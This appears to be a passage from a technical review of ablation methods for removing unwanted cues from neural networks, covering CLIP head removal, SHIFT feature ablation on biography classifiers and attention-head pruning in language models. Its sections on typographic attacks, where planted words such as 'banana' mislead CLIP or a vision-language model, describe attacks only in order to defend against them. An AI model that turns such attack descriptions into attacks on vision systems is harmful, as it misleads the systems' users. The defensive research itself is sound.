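The drop in accuracy is surprising, since the backgrounds in these photographs are supposed to mislead the classifier. Either the damage from removing the heads outweighed the benefit of removing the background cue, or the backgrounds were not what made the photographs hard. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) supports the second explanation, arguing that CounterAnimal's accuracy-based division into easy and hard photographs can't diagnose reliance on the background because accuracy may drop for other reasons.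 If so, removing location heads could have helped little on this set, and the drop is almost entirely collateral damage. The datasets also differ in more than the number of classes, since CounterAnimal requires much finer distinctions and has real backgrounds.

How much the removal reduced accuracy on animals in their usual habitats, the easy photographs, is unknown. Yeo and colleagues report a gap in accuracy between the easy and hard photographs for each method, but for each model the gap and the hard-set accuracy always add up to the same number, such as 81.9 for ViT-L, so they apparently used the intact network's score on the easy photographs throughout. The loss on the easy photographs might well be larger, since the background is a useful clue in them.

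### Background heads and association heads

Locate-Then-Correct, the method Yeo and colleagues propose, doesn't rely on labels written by a person. Using only pictures with a misleading background, it identifies the head that made the largest direct contribution to each decision. Heads that rank first more often in the network's mistakes than in its correct answers count as spurious, while those that rank first more often in correct answers count as helping to recognise the bird. The method mean-ablates the spurious heads, then strengthens the bird heads along directions that describe visible differences between the classes, a step called knowledge injection.

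In ViT-L, this selection found a single spurious head. Ablating it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 51.8%, while the removal based on hand labels reached 61.8%. The hand-labelled removal eliminated more of the unwanted property but also harmed the thousand-way task. A researcher setting a threshold has to choose between these outcomes, as Greenblatt described.

The full method reached 74.6% on Waterbirds. On CounterAnimal, where it reused the spurious heads from Waterbirds, it scored 66.3% with ViT-L, slightly above the intact network's 66.1%. This score includes the effect of knowledge injection, so it doesn't show that removing a few well-chosen heads is harmless on a hard task. On Waterbirds, injection without ablation already reached 72.9%, so the ablation added little in this model.

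Yeo and colleagues also changed the task to naming the background and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. These were different from the heads behind the bird mistakes. Ablating the heads that contributed most sharply reduced the network's ability to name the background. Ablating the heads behind the bird mistakes reduced it much less, and had little effect when the network had to name the bird and the background together. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the heads behind the mistakes encode an association between background and bird.

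A person who searches by resemblance, reading TEXTSPAN sentences for mentions of places, will mostly find heads that encode the background itself rather than its association with the class. Removing these heads weakens the association, but it also removes information about where the picture was taken, which another task may need. An attribute and its association can't always be separated, though. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the analysis for gender and occupation, the same heads encoded gender and its association with occupations.

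### Removing the heads that read text

Text in a picture can also mislead CLIP. If someone writes "banana" on a note and sticks it to another object, CLIP may classify the picture as a banana. These typographic attacks work because captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so CLIP learned to read. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible and switched them off in five CLIP models: the three sizes above and the larger ViT-G and ViT-bigG.

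They first scored how strongly each head responds to writing. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention that fell on patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

The selection then tests the effect of removing each head, from the highest score to the lowest. The tests use ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and a copy of that set with misleading words added to the pictures. A head joins the removal list only if removing it improves accuracy on the pictures with added words and keeps the total drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures below 1 percentage point. The search stops when removing a head would break this limit, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

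Hufe and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero at the class token only. Later layers then process the altered class token, whereas Gandelsman's edit changes only the final sum. The number of heads removed ranged from 8 in ViT-B to 29 in ViT-L and ViT-G. They report the largest share of heads removed as 10.1%, for ViT-L, based on a total of 288. That total implies twelve heads per layer, but ViT-L has sixteen, so the true share is nearer 7.6%.

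Accuracy on the attacked version of ImageNet-100 rose by 16.7 to 22.1 points, for example from 51.9% to 72.2% in ViT-L. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 changed by less than a point, but the stopping rule was designed to ensure this. Other datasets, which were not used in the selection, are a better test of collateral damage.

Food-101 has 101 kinds of dish, and Aircraft has 100 variants of aeroplane, which look much more alike. Both have almost the same number of classes as ImageNet-100, but the removal lowered ViT-L's accuracy most on Aircraft, which requires the finest distinctions. Accuracy fell by 0.24 percentage points on ImageNet-100, 1.17 on Food-101 and 1.74 on Aircraft. The intact model's accuracy on Aircraft was only 36.4%, so the drop there was 4.9% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.3% on Food-101 and 0.3% on ImageNet-100.

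This pattern isn't clear in the other models. ViT-G lost between 0.7% and 0.8% of its above-chance accuracy on all three datasets, and ViT-H gained slightly on Aircraft. Some of ViT-L's loss may also have little to do with the difficulty of the task. Aeroplanes often have writing on them that helps to identify the type, and the network may simply have lost that clue.

Results from a medical version of CLIP are further evidence against a general collapse in accuracy. Hufe and colleagues selected heads using a two-way choice between benign and malignant skin lesions. Removing those heads lowered ordinary accuracy on that task from 77.8% to 77.5%, but raised it from 35.7% to 40.2% on a dataset with seven diagnoses and from 32.0% to 32.5% on one with eight.

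Removing these heads does little harm, perhaps partly because they do little when a picture contains no writing. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head attended more to the picture when text was present and more to the class token when text was absent. The ordinary ImageNet pictures that drew its attention contained watermarks or copyright tags. If a component does almost nothing on ordinary pictures, removing it will do little harm there, even if no other part of the network duplicates it.

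### Whether the network can still read

Before the removal, a linear probe on the final class token identified the added word with over 99% accuracy in every model. Hufe and colleagues used IIIT5K, a set of pictures of single words, to test how much reading ability remained afterwards. CLIP had to pick the right word from a list of 50 in the easier version and 1,000 in the harder one.

This comparison isolates the effect of difficulty better than comparing Waterbirds with CounterAnimal, because the network, the removal and the pictures stay the same and only the number of possible answers changes. The figures for the four larger models are as follows.

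| Model | 50 words | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 1,000 words | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 47% | 35.8% → 15.3% | 57% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 20% | 35.0% → 26.4% | 25% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% → 51.4% | 22% | 37.3% → 27.3% | 27% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 28% | 45.1% → 29.4% | 35% |

The harder version lost a larger share in all four models, as the margin model predicts, even though it lost fewer raw points. A list twenty times as long increased the share lost by only about a quarter.

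The table also shows that the ablation missed copies, because much of the reading ability survived. Scores on the shorter list were still 35% to 54%, where chance is 2%. These scores probably underestimate the information that remains, because the test counts a word as readable only if the picture's representation still matches CLIP's own representation of that word. A probe trained on the ablated network might recover more.

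The removal also left the patch positions unchanged. Many systems that answer questions about pictures pass CLIP's patch outputs to a language model, so text in the picture remains available to that model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the protection in such systems.

Text also continued to influence ordinary classification. In ViT-G, misleading words lowered accuracy by 36.5 points before the heads were removed and by 13.8 points afterward. Only part of the remaining loss arises because the words cover the object. When Hufe and colleagues left the network intact and blurred the text in the picture, ViT-G scored 79.6% on pictures with misleading words, compared with 68.8% after head removal. Blurring was more accurate than head removal on these pictures in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points.

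Removing the text-reading heads makes the network worse at reading, so it would be a poor choice for sorting scanned documents or recognising street signs. Hufe and colleagues advise against using it for such tasks. The approach rests on the assumption that reading is unwanted, but many users find CLIP useful partly because it can read.

### Suppressing heads only when they fire strongly

Text-reading heads are nearly inactive on ordinary pictures, so a defence could leave them unchanged until they become active. Liu and colleagues tried this but selected the heads differently. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, for each head and scored its units in two ways. The first score measures the similarity between the pictures that activate a unit. It is low for units that respond to writing, because a shampoo bottle and a book cover may have only their lettering in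 common. The second score measures how much the unit's activity depends on the patches that contain text.

In the selected heads, they redirected the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, so that the heads could no longer bring in anything from the picture. They tested a version that does this for every picture and an adaptive version. The adaptive version measures the size φ of a head's contribution to the class token and suppresses the head only if

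(φ − μ)/σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text, and θ is a threshold chosen for each model.

The constant version provides some of the best evidence that the earlier search had missed heads, because a different search removed considerably more of the unwanted property with nearly the same loss of ordinary accuracy. Using the score based on text patches, it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures by an average of 0.4 points across the five models, compared with 0.3 points for Dyslexify. On photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 63.7% for Dyslexify and 45.6% for the intact models.

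Selecting heads by the similarity of their pictures worked even better on the sticky notes, at 82.4%, but lowered the score on ordinary pictures more, by 1.0 point on average and 3.3 points in ViT-bigG. Some of the selected heads evidently helped with ordinary pictures. The adaptive version left them on for those pictures, which cut the losses to 0.2 and 0.4 points, but the sticky-note score fell to 76.8%.

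The twenty random removals, which took out the same number of late heads, lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, depending on the model, and by 62.1 points in the worst case. The wanted ability is therefore not redundant enough in CLIP for a researcher to safely remove an arbitrary set of late heads, and careful selection kept the loss in accuracy small.

The adaptive version doesn't solve the problem for tasks that need reading, because it suppresses the heads when an image contains text. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this loss. The selected heads respond to the general look of print, and in ViT-B, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words. The heads might not respond to handwriting, heavily distorted text or very faint text, which the evaluation didn't cover.

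The advantage over random removal also nearly disappeared in systems that pass all patches to a language model. Liu and colleagues tested Gemma-3 12B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on three sets of 3,166 questions with increasingly strong typographic attacks. Removing the selected heads from its image encoder raised accuracy by about one point on the easy and medium sets, and removing a single random selection of the same size did equally well. The choice of heads made a difference only on the hard set, where the two results differed by 28 questions.

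## Removing gender features from a biography classifier

The heads removed from CLIP often did several jobs at once, which made them hard to label. SHIFT, which Marks developed after the forum exchange, instead removes sparse autoencoder features, which are much narrower. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it to remove gender from a classifier of professional biographies. The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender.

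The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well using gender or evidence of profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly on half of it.

### How SHIFT selects features

The classifier is a small addition to Pythia-70M. The language model reads a biography, and the researchers average its internal activity at the end of the penultimate layer over all the tokens. A linear classifier then predicts the profession from this average. Training changes only the linear classifier and leaves the language model as it was. SHIFT then takes these steps:

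1. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the activity at 16 places in the network as a sum of features, plus an error term that they fail to capture. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, so there are about half a million candidates.
2. The researchers estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss, which measures its error on the training set. The effect is the loss with the feature set to zero minus the loss with the feature intact. Half a million separate experiments would take too long, so they measure the slope of the loss at ten points between zero and the feature's normal value, and multiply the average slope by the size of the change.
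3. They keep the features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. In this experiment, 67 did.
4. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features most, and at the words whose probabilities change most without it, then decides whether the feature is relevant to profession.
5. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
6. If they wish, they retrain the linear classifier on the same training set.

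Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they ablated it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

SHIFT therefore removes a feature only if it affects the classifier's decision and a person judges it irrelevant. The person doesn't need examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, and doesn't have to know beforehand that gender is the problem.

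### What the removal cost

The table gives results on the balanced test set, as percentages. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the one predicted from gender alone. A classifier that ignores gender scores 50% there.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
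| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The intact classifier is a poor baseline for measuring collateral damage, because it mostly wasn't recognising professions. A classifier trained on balanced data is a better baseline, since it shows how well profession can be predicted from this network without using gender. That classifier scored 43 points above chance, and the ablated classifier scored 4.5 points lower, a loss of about 10%.

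The two accuracy columns also give a rough estimate of how the classifier did on male professors and female nurses together. Guessing from gender gives the right profession for these people, so with four equal groups their average accuracy is the profession score plus the gender score minus 50. It fell from 99.3% to 92.5% after the ablation, but the classifier trained on balanced data scores 92.4% on the same people, so the drop is no larger than losing a helpful cue would produce. The ablated classifier falls short of the balanced one only on female professors and male nurses, where its accuracy was 84.5% against 93.6%. Some of that gap may be because gender still misleads it.

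The human judgements were good. Marks and colleagues also used labels from the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to gender-based answers. Ablating these gave no higher accuracy on profession than ablating the features people had chosen, and lower accuracy in the worst-performing group. Ablating neurons chosen in the same way worked much less well than ablating features, because the neurons that carried gender also helped to recognise professions. Removing 55 random features changed almost nothing, but that is a weak control because there are half a million features and most are inactive on any given text.

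### Retraining as a search for missed copies

The retrained classifier learned from the same biographies of male professors and female nurses as the first, so gender still predicted the labels. If a strong copy of gender had survived the ablation, the classifier could have relied on it again. It could even have used copies that the first classifier did not use, which the attribution step would have missed. But its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time, which is stronger evidence against missed copies than the ablation result alone.

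This doesn't prove that the gender information was gone. A linear classifier that can use either of two cues relies more on the stronger one, so a weak trace of gender might have survived unused. The autoencoders also miss between 1% and 15% of the variance in the network's activity, and SHIFT leaves that part untouched. Training a probe to predict gender from the ablated network would be a more direct check. Ideally the probe would be nonlinear, because He and colleagues could still read a lot from faces after linear erasure.

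Retraining the linear classifier also raised profession accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%, which recovered the whole loss and matched training on balanced data. The network's activity therefore still contained the information about professions after the ablation, but in a form that the old classifier no longer fitted. It is unclear whether retraining a linear classifier would be enough to restore an ability that takes many layers to compute.

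### Ten features or a list of words

In 2025 another group of researchers reanalysed the experiment and argued that Bias in Bios is too simple to validate SHIFT. They started with the ten of the 55 features that belong to the embedding, which represents each token by itself, before any layer has taken the context into account.

| What they removed | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
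| The 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words in the biographies | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Removing the ten features that mostly amount to a word list produced nearly all of the gain. Removing only the other 45 also produced most of it, at least on average. Removing either set alone gained more than 22 points, but removing both gained under 27. The gains should roughly add up if the two sets held separate copies of the information about gender. The ceiling of about 93% explains part of the overlap. The rest is what one would expect if later layers get most of their information about gender from the words, so that removing either set stops much of that information from getting through. This kind of redundancy is milder than independent copies, because a search that finds the source can miss much of what depends on it and still work.

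Without the embedding features on the list, accuracy in the worst group was 17.5 points lower, while average accuracy was less than 5 points lower.

For the last row of the table, the critics deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier. It did as well as SHIFT with retraining, but the critics had also moved the classifier to an earlier layer. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%. With another language model, a classifier trained on just the embeddings of the edited biographies, without any of the model's layers, reached 92.7%.

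So the task is easy because individual words indicate the profession, other words indicate the gender, and the two sets hardly overlap. The number of classes matters little. Success here is weak evidence about removing properties that a network must infer from context, such as whether people generally believe a statement.

When conceding this point in a comment, Marks distinguished between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler ones. SHIFT could have failed the first test if ablation had left enough gender information for a retrained classifier to learn it again, but that didn't happen. SHIFT doesn't beat simpler methods on this task.

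Marks also warned against defending SHIFT by arguing that word deletion will fail on other tasks while SHIFT has no reason to. SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case both would fail on the same tasks. SHIFT still has one practical advantage, since it can expose a spurious cue nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires a researcher to know the cue already.

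A little evidence suggests that SHIFT can do more than delete words. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed gender features from different parts of the same network. Ablating features only in the last two of the five layers raised profession accuracy from 59% to 81%. Accuracy reached 90% when they ablated features only in the last of those layers, using a TopK autoencoder, a newer type that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Marks called this kind of evidence very weak, which is reasonable because a feature in a late layer may still do little more than mark the word "she".

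### Larger models lose more before retraining

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the biography test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task stayed the same, so the comparison shows how the side effects of a removal can change at a fixed level of difficulty.

| Model | Trained on balanced data | SHIFT, not retrained | Shortfall, as share of above-chance accuracy | SHIFT, retrained |
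|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 93.0% | 88.5% | 10% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.1% | 72.8% | 49% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7% | 77.1% | 41% | 96.0% |

The Gemma models lost between 40% and 50% of the accuracy they should have had on this task, which is unexpected given the claim about easy tasks. Retraining a single linear layer recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, so little of the drop came from lost knowledge.

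In Gemma-2-2B, a misplaced cut-off between the two professions is probably part of the explanation. Accuracy in the worst group was 43.7%. Combined with the other scores, this implies that the classifier was right about 44% of the time on one of the two groups whose gender is misleading and about 99% of the time on the other, so it was giving one profession far too often. Zero ablation removes the features' average contributions, which can push every score in the same direction. Mean ablation should avoid much of that shift. The published version of the SHIFT paper also tested Gemma-2-2B and found a similar pattern, with 76.0% accuracy overall and 50.0% in the worst group.

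Yin and colleagues' paper mainly introduces CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the features. It fits a linear model that predicts the profession from the features of one layer, with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients and removes those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds of computing, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and removed 59 features rather than 71. Accuracy was slightly higher than with SHIFT on all three models, both before retraining (90.5%, 77.5% and 81.5%) and after it (94.2%, 95.1% and 96.9%). Removing fewer features thus worked as well, which suggests that SHIFT removes some unnecessarily.

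The simple baselines also caught up as the models grew. One of them, concept bottleneck probing, compares each biography with twenty words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it by those similarities alone, without removing anything. It reached only 83.3% on Pythia-70M, but on Gemma-2-9B it reached 94.7%, with 91.5% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. If a researcher can describe the wanted property, listing words related to it may be easier than finding everything to remove.

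### Removal scores on other tasks

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a version of SHIFT that could test many autoencoders without a person reading features. They replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and defined a score that makes different tasks comparable:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the wanted label − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that the ablation brought the classifier to the level of one trained on the wanted label. The score for the original Pythia-70M experiment, without retraining, is 0.86.

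Karvonen and colleagues chose features by multiplying how strongly each one pushes the classifier's answer when active by how much its average activity differs between the two classes. The second factor discards features that fire equally often for both. The language model then judged whether each selected feature was related to the concept. It often scored related features as unrelated, so the researchers counted features with even a faint connection as related. Skipping the language model's judgments gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two versions.

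Karvonen and colleagues also added a second pair of professions, architects and journalists. With Gemma-2-2B, they had to make profession the unwanted property instead of gender, because their classifier relied more on profession. The table shows the best result from any of their autoencoders.

| Model | Professions | Wanted property | Unwanted property | Unwanted influence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
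| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Profession, 72% → 91% | Gender, 77% → 52% | 7% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Profession, 63% → 88% | Gender, 86% → 53% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Gender, 64% → 83% | Profession, 86% → 65% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Gender, 69% → 94% | Profession, 80% → 55% | 17% |

The last column shows how much of the unwanted property's score above 50% remained after the ablation. Gender almost disappeared, while a substantial part of profession survived. That makes sense if a few pronouns and names carry most of the gender, while dozens of words about research, patients or buildings each carry a little of the profession. A search for everything that resembles the property then has more to find when the property is profession. But the model changed along with the property, so the larger network may be part of the reason. Karvonen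 and colleagues found that larger models needed more ablated features before differences between autoencoders became clear.

They ran the same test on Amazon reviews, where the two properties were the kind of product and whether the reviewer liked it. They used only Gemma-2-2B, because classifiers built on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the product. Ablation again improved the biased classifiers, and the same types of autoencoder did best. Marks suggested this task for comparing SHIFT with word deletion. It should be a fairer test than the biographies, because reviewers can express disappointment in many more ways than biographers can indicate gender with words like "she".

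Their other score, targeted probe perturbation, measures collateral damage more directly. It needs a dataset with several classes, such as professions, and a probe for each. The researchers ablate the features most important for one class and compare the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others. A high score requires good selection recall and few false positives. However, each probe still makes a two-way choice, so adding classes doesn't make the task harder in the way that choosing among a thousand options would.

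In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied both scores to more than 200 autoencoders, ablating 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 features. They set features to zero because this removes all of the property's influence only if the list contains every feature that carries it, which makes it a demanding test of completeness. Forcing a few features to strongly negative values, as some unlearning attempts do, can change a model's behaviour even when the list is incomplete. The comparison between autoencoder types gave similar results for any number of features from 5 to 50.

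In that comparison, Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest on both removal tests, although they were slightly worse than the most accurate type at reproducing a network's activity. They learn a small set of broad features inside larger sets of finer ones. Their advantage in removal grew with the number of features. The likely reason involves two ways in which autoencoders break concepts up.

### How a complete-looking list misses features

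The first is feature splitting. An autoencoder with few features may have a single one for female pronouns. One with many more may have separate features for "she" at the start of a sentence, "she" in medical writing and "her" before a job title. Each is easy to label, but the effect of gender is divided among them. Suppose that gender has a total effect of 1 on the classifier and that the researcher inspects only features with an effect above 0.1. A single gender feature would be well above this threshold. If the effect is split equally among twenty features, each has an effect of 0.05, and the researcher inspects none of them.

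The other is feature absorption, which *SAEBench* also measures. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Training rewards an autoencoder for using few active features at a time. When the text mentions a pig, the autoencoder can use one fewer by letting the "pig" feature also stand for "mammal" and leaving the "mammal" feature off. The "mammal" feature then means "mammal, except pigs", although you can't tell this from its label. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

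The same could happen with gender. A feature labelled "female" might not activate on the name "Mary" because a separate "Mary" feature carries both the name and the gender. Someone reading the list of features would see a clear "female" feature, remove it and think they had removed gender. The network might then retain little gender information on average across all biographies, but it would still retain much of it for biographies of people called Mary.

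Splitting and absorption need different remedies. Lowering the threshold helps with splitting but leaves more features to inspect. It helps less with absorption, because a feature that responds only to "Mary" looks like a feature for a name, and someone trying to preserve the network's knowledge of names might well decide to keep it.

### Features that correlate and features that cause

A feature's resemblance to a property is separate from its effect on the answer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared searching for features by resemblance with searching by effect. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names with a race or gender, the ability they wanted to keep, and to match 41 professions with a race or gender, which reveals its stereotypes. They also asked it what level of education each profession requires.

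For each task, the researchers ranked the features in every layer in two ways and took the top 100 from each ranking. The correlation ranking is based on how strongly a feature's activity correlates with the demographic label. The attribution ranking is based on the feature's estimated causal effect on the model's answer. They also tried the features in both lists, and those only in the attribution list.

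They measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

bias = sum over categories c of P(c) × log(P(c)/R(c))

P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. R(c) is equal across categories for race and gender, and comes from US labour statistics for education. The bias is zero when P and R are the same.

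Ablating the attribution features for matching names with a race reduced racial bias in the profession task by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. Ablating the correlation features for matching professions with a race reduced accuracy on names by 14.5%, about a fifth of the model's accuracy above chance, and hardly reduced the bias. For race, then, ranking features by resemblance selected many that the model needed for the names task and few that produced the stereotype.

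The result for education was the opposite. Ablating attribution features raised the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for nearly every profession. Ablating correlation features lowered it by 30.7%. So neither kind of search is safer in general. Removing only the features that both searches found was not safer either. For race, this kept accuracy on names but in some cases raised the bias by over 95%.

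Even the successful removals left most of the stereotype in place. The best result for gender was a 6.1% reduction in bias, with a 0.8% gain in accuracy on names. If a model had called 90% of nurses female, a reduction of that size would lower the figure to about 89%. Shan and Mueller found no change in gender bias for most professions. Racial bias fell for engineers, sheriffs and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

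Accuracy on names also stayed surprisingly high. The best gender result came from removing the features with the largest estimated effect on matching names with a gender, which should have damaged that ability. The model may have had spare copies of the ability, or the estimates may have identified the wrong features. Shan and Mueller also ablated the features only at the last token of each name or profession, so the model may have used the same information from other tokens. If spare copies are the explanation, the result fits the missed-copies claim, since the ability and most of the stereotype survived together.

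Many of the features that attribution selected responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to any mention of race or gender. Someone removing every feature whose label looked related to race would probably have left them in. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses this kind of language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with particular groups.

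## Removing attention heads from language models

An attention head is a much coarser target than the features SHIFT removes. A small language model has a few dozen heads and a larger one has thousands, and each head may be used for many tasks. Researchers began removing many heads at once in 2019, mainly to learn how many a network needs and whether it could run faster without the rest.

### Pruning the least useful heads first

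Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated attention heads in an English-to-French translation network and in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time from the part of the translation network that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of its 96 heads significantly changed the translation score when removed, and removing four of those raised it.

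They then ranked all the heads by how sensitive the network's error was to each, and removed the least important first. The translator could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance, but removing more made performance fall sharply. Versions of BERT fine-tuned for other tasks could lose 50% for judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, or 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

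The share of heads that could be removed without much damage fell roughly as the tasks got harder, from a two-way choice about sentiment to writing a whole sentence in French. But the translator is a different network, and much of its sensitivity to removal came from one kind of head, which gives the output side access to the source sentence. Removing more than 60% of those heads ruined the translations. With 80% of the other kinds removed, the translator still scored about 30, down from 36, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100.

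Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, made a fairer comparison, using the same network design for two kinds of English–Russian translation. The harder was WMT, a standard translation dataset whose sentences average 24 tokens, and the easier was film subtitles, which average 8. When they pruned only the heads that read the source sentence, removing 38 of 48 lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on WMT, and removing 44 of 48 lowered it by 0.25 on subtitles. When they pruned all kinds of head, the score fell more on the harder task. It dropped from 29.6 to 28.9 on WMT with 26 of 144 heads left, and from 32.4 to 32.3 on subtitles with 28 left.

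These losses are small partly because Voita and colleagues kept training the network while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could take over some of the work. Both teams also removed the heads that mattered least. A targeted ablation removes heads chosen for what they do, so it should reduce performance more than these figures suggest.

### Finding the heads a task depends on

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads whose removal breaks one ability. The obvious method is to ablate each head in turn, remove the worst one permanently and start again. For five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, that takes 5,120 evaluations. Their method needs only 100 or 200 for a given setting:

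1. Choose a small set of questions that test the ability, typically 100.
2. Zero-ablate a random 1% to 5% of the heads and record the accuracy. Repeat with other random sets, switching each head off about equally often.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the accuracy from the list of heads that were off.
4. Ablate the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The third step has more unknowns than measurements, so it needs an extra assumption, which is that only a few heads matter. The method, called Lasso, chooses the baseline β₀ and the head effects x to minimise

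(1/2M) × sum over runs of (accuracy − β₀ − sum of x for the heads that were off)² + λ × sum of |x|

where M is the number of runs. As in CircuitLasso, the last term pushes most of the effects to zero. If k heads out of N matter, the theory of compressed sensing suggests that the number of runs needed grows only as k log(N/k).

The model also treats the heads' effects as additive, so it can rarely detect an OR gate, where either of two heads is enough on its own. If each run ablates each head independently with 2% probability, both heads in a given pair are ablated together in only one run in 2,500 on average. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 runs is about 4%.

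The table shows how removing five heads affected two of the six models. The last column is the average loss over four multiple-choice benchmarks unrelated to the target. The swearing score is the number of swear words in the answers, relative to the intact model.

| Model | Ability removed | Score before and after | Share lost | Points lost on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 1.0 |
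| Llama-3.1-8B | Short programs (MBPP) | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swearing | 100 → 20.0 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | 65.5 → 47.2 | 28% | 2.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths word problems | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Short programs | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Swearing | 100 → 38.8 | 61% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rhyming | 38.9 → 11.2 | 71% | 3.6 |

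Removing a single head sometimes does much of the damage. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top maths head cut the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 50.4% and left the average on the other benchmarks unchanged. Removing one head also cut swearing by 82%. That looks like a simple way to remove an unwanted property, although a word count can't show whether the model has lost the words or is only less likely to write them.

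Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by an average of 6.0 points (standard deviation 5.8), compared with 40.6 points for the five selected heads. Most other tasks lost less than 3 points when random heads were removed. This model is evidently much more tolerant of random damage than CLIP was, but five heads are only 0.5% of its total.

Rhyming gives some of the clearest evidence for the missed-copies claim. The slow search re-tests every head after each removal. Removing the five heads it found lowered the model's rhyming score by 59.3 of its 65.5 points, while the best run of the fast search lowered it by only 34.5. Scores on other benchmarks fell by almost the same amount in both cases (2.7 and 2.8 points), so a researcher could not have told from them that the fast search had left about half of the rhyming ability in place. Removing heads chosen by testing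 each one only once lowered the rhyming score by 43.4 points, so much of the slow search's advantage came from finding heads that mattered only after others had been removed. For swearing, the fast search did nearly as well as the slow one.

### Whether harder tasks lose more

None of these papers reports how collateral damage changes with the difficulty of the other tasks, but Bair and colleagues give separate scores for the four benchmarks, which allow a rough check. The next table shows the loss on each benchmark, corrected for guessing and averaged over all six models and all four removals.

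| Benchmark | Choices | Intact accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 2 | 81% | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 4 | 75% | 1.7 | 3.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 65% | 1.3 | 3.8% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 4 | 51% | 1.1 | 4.5% |

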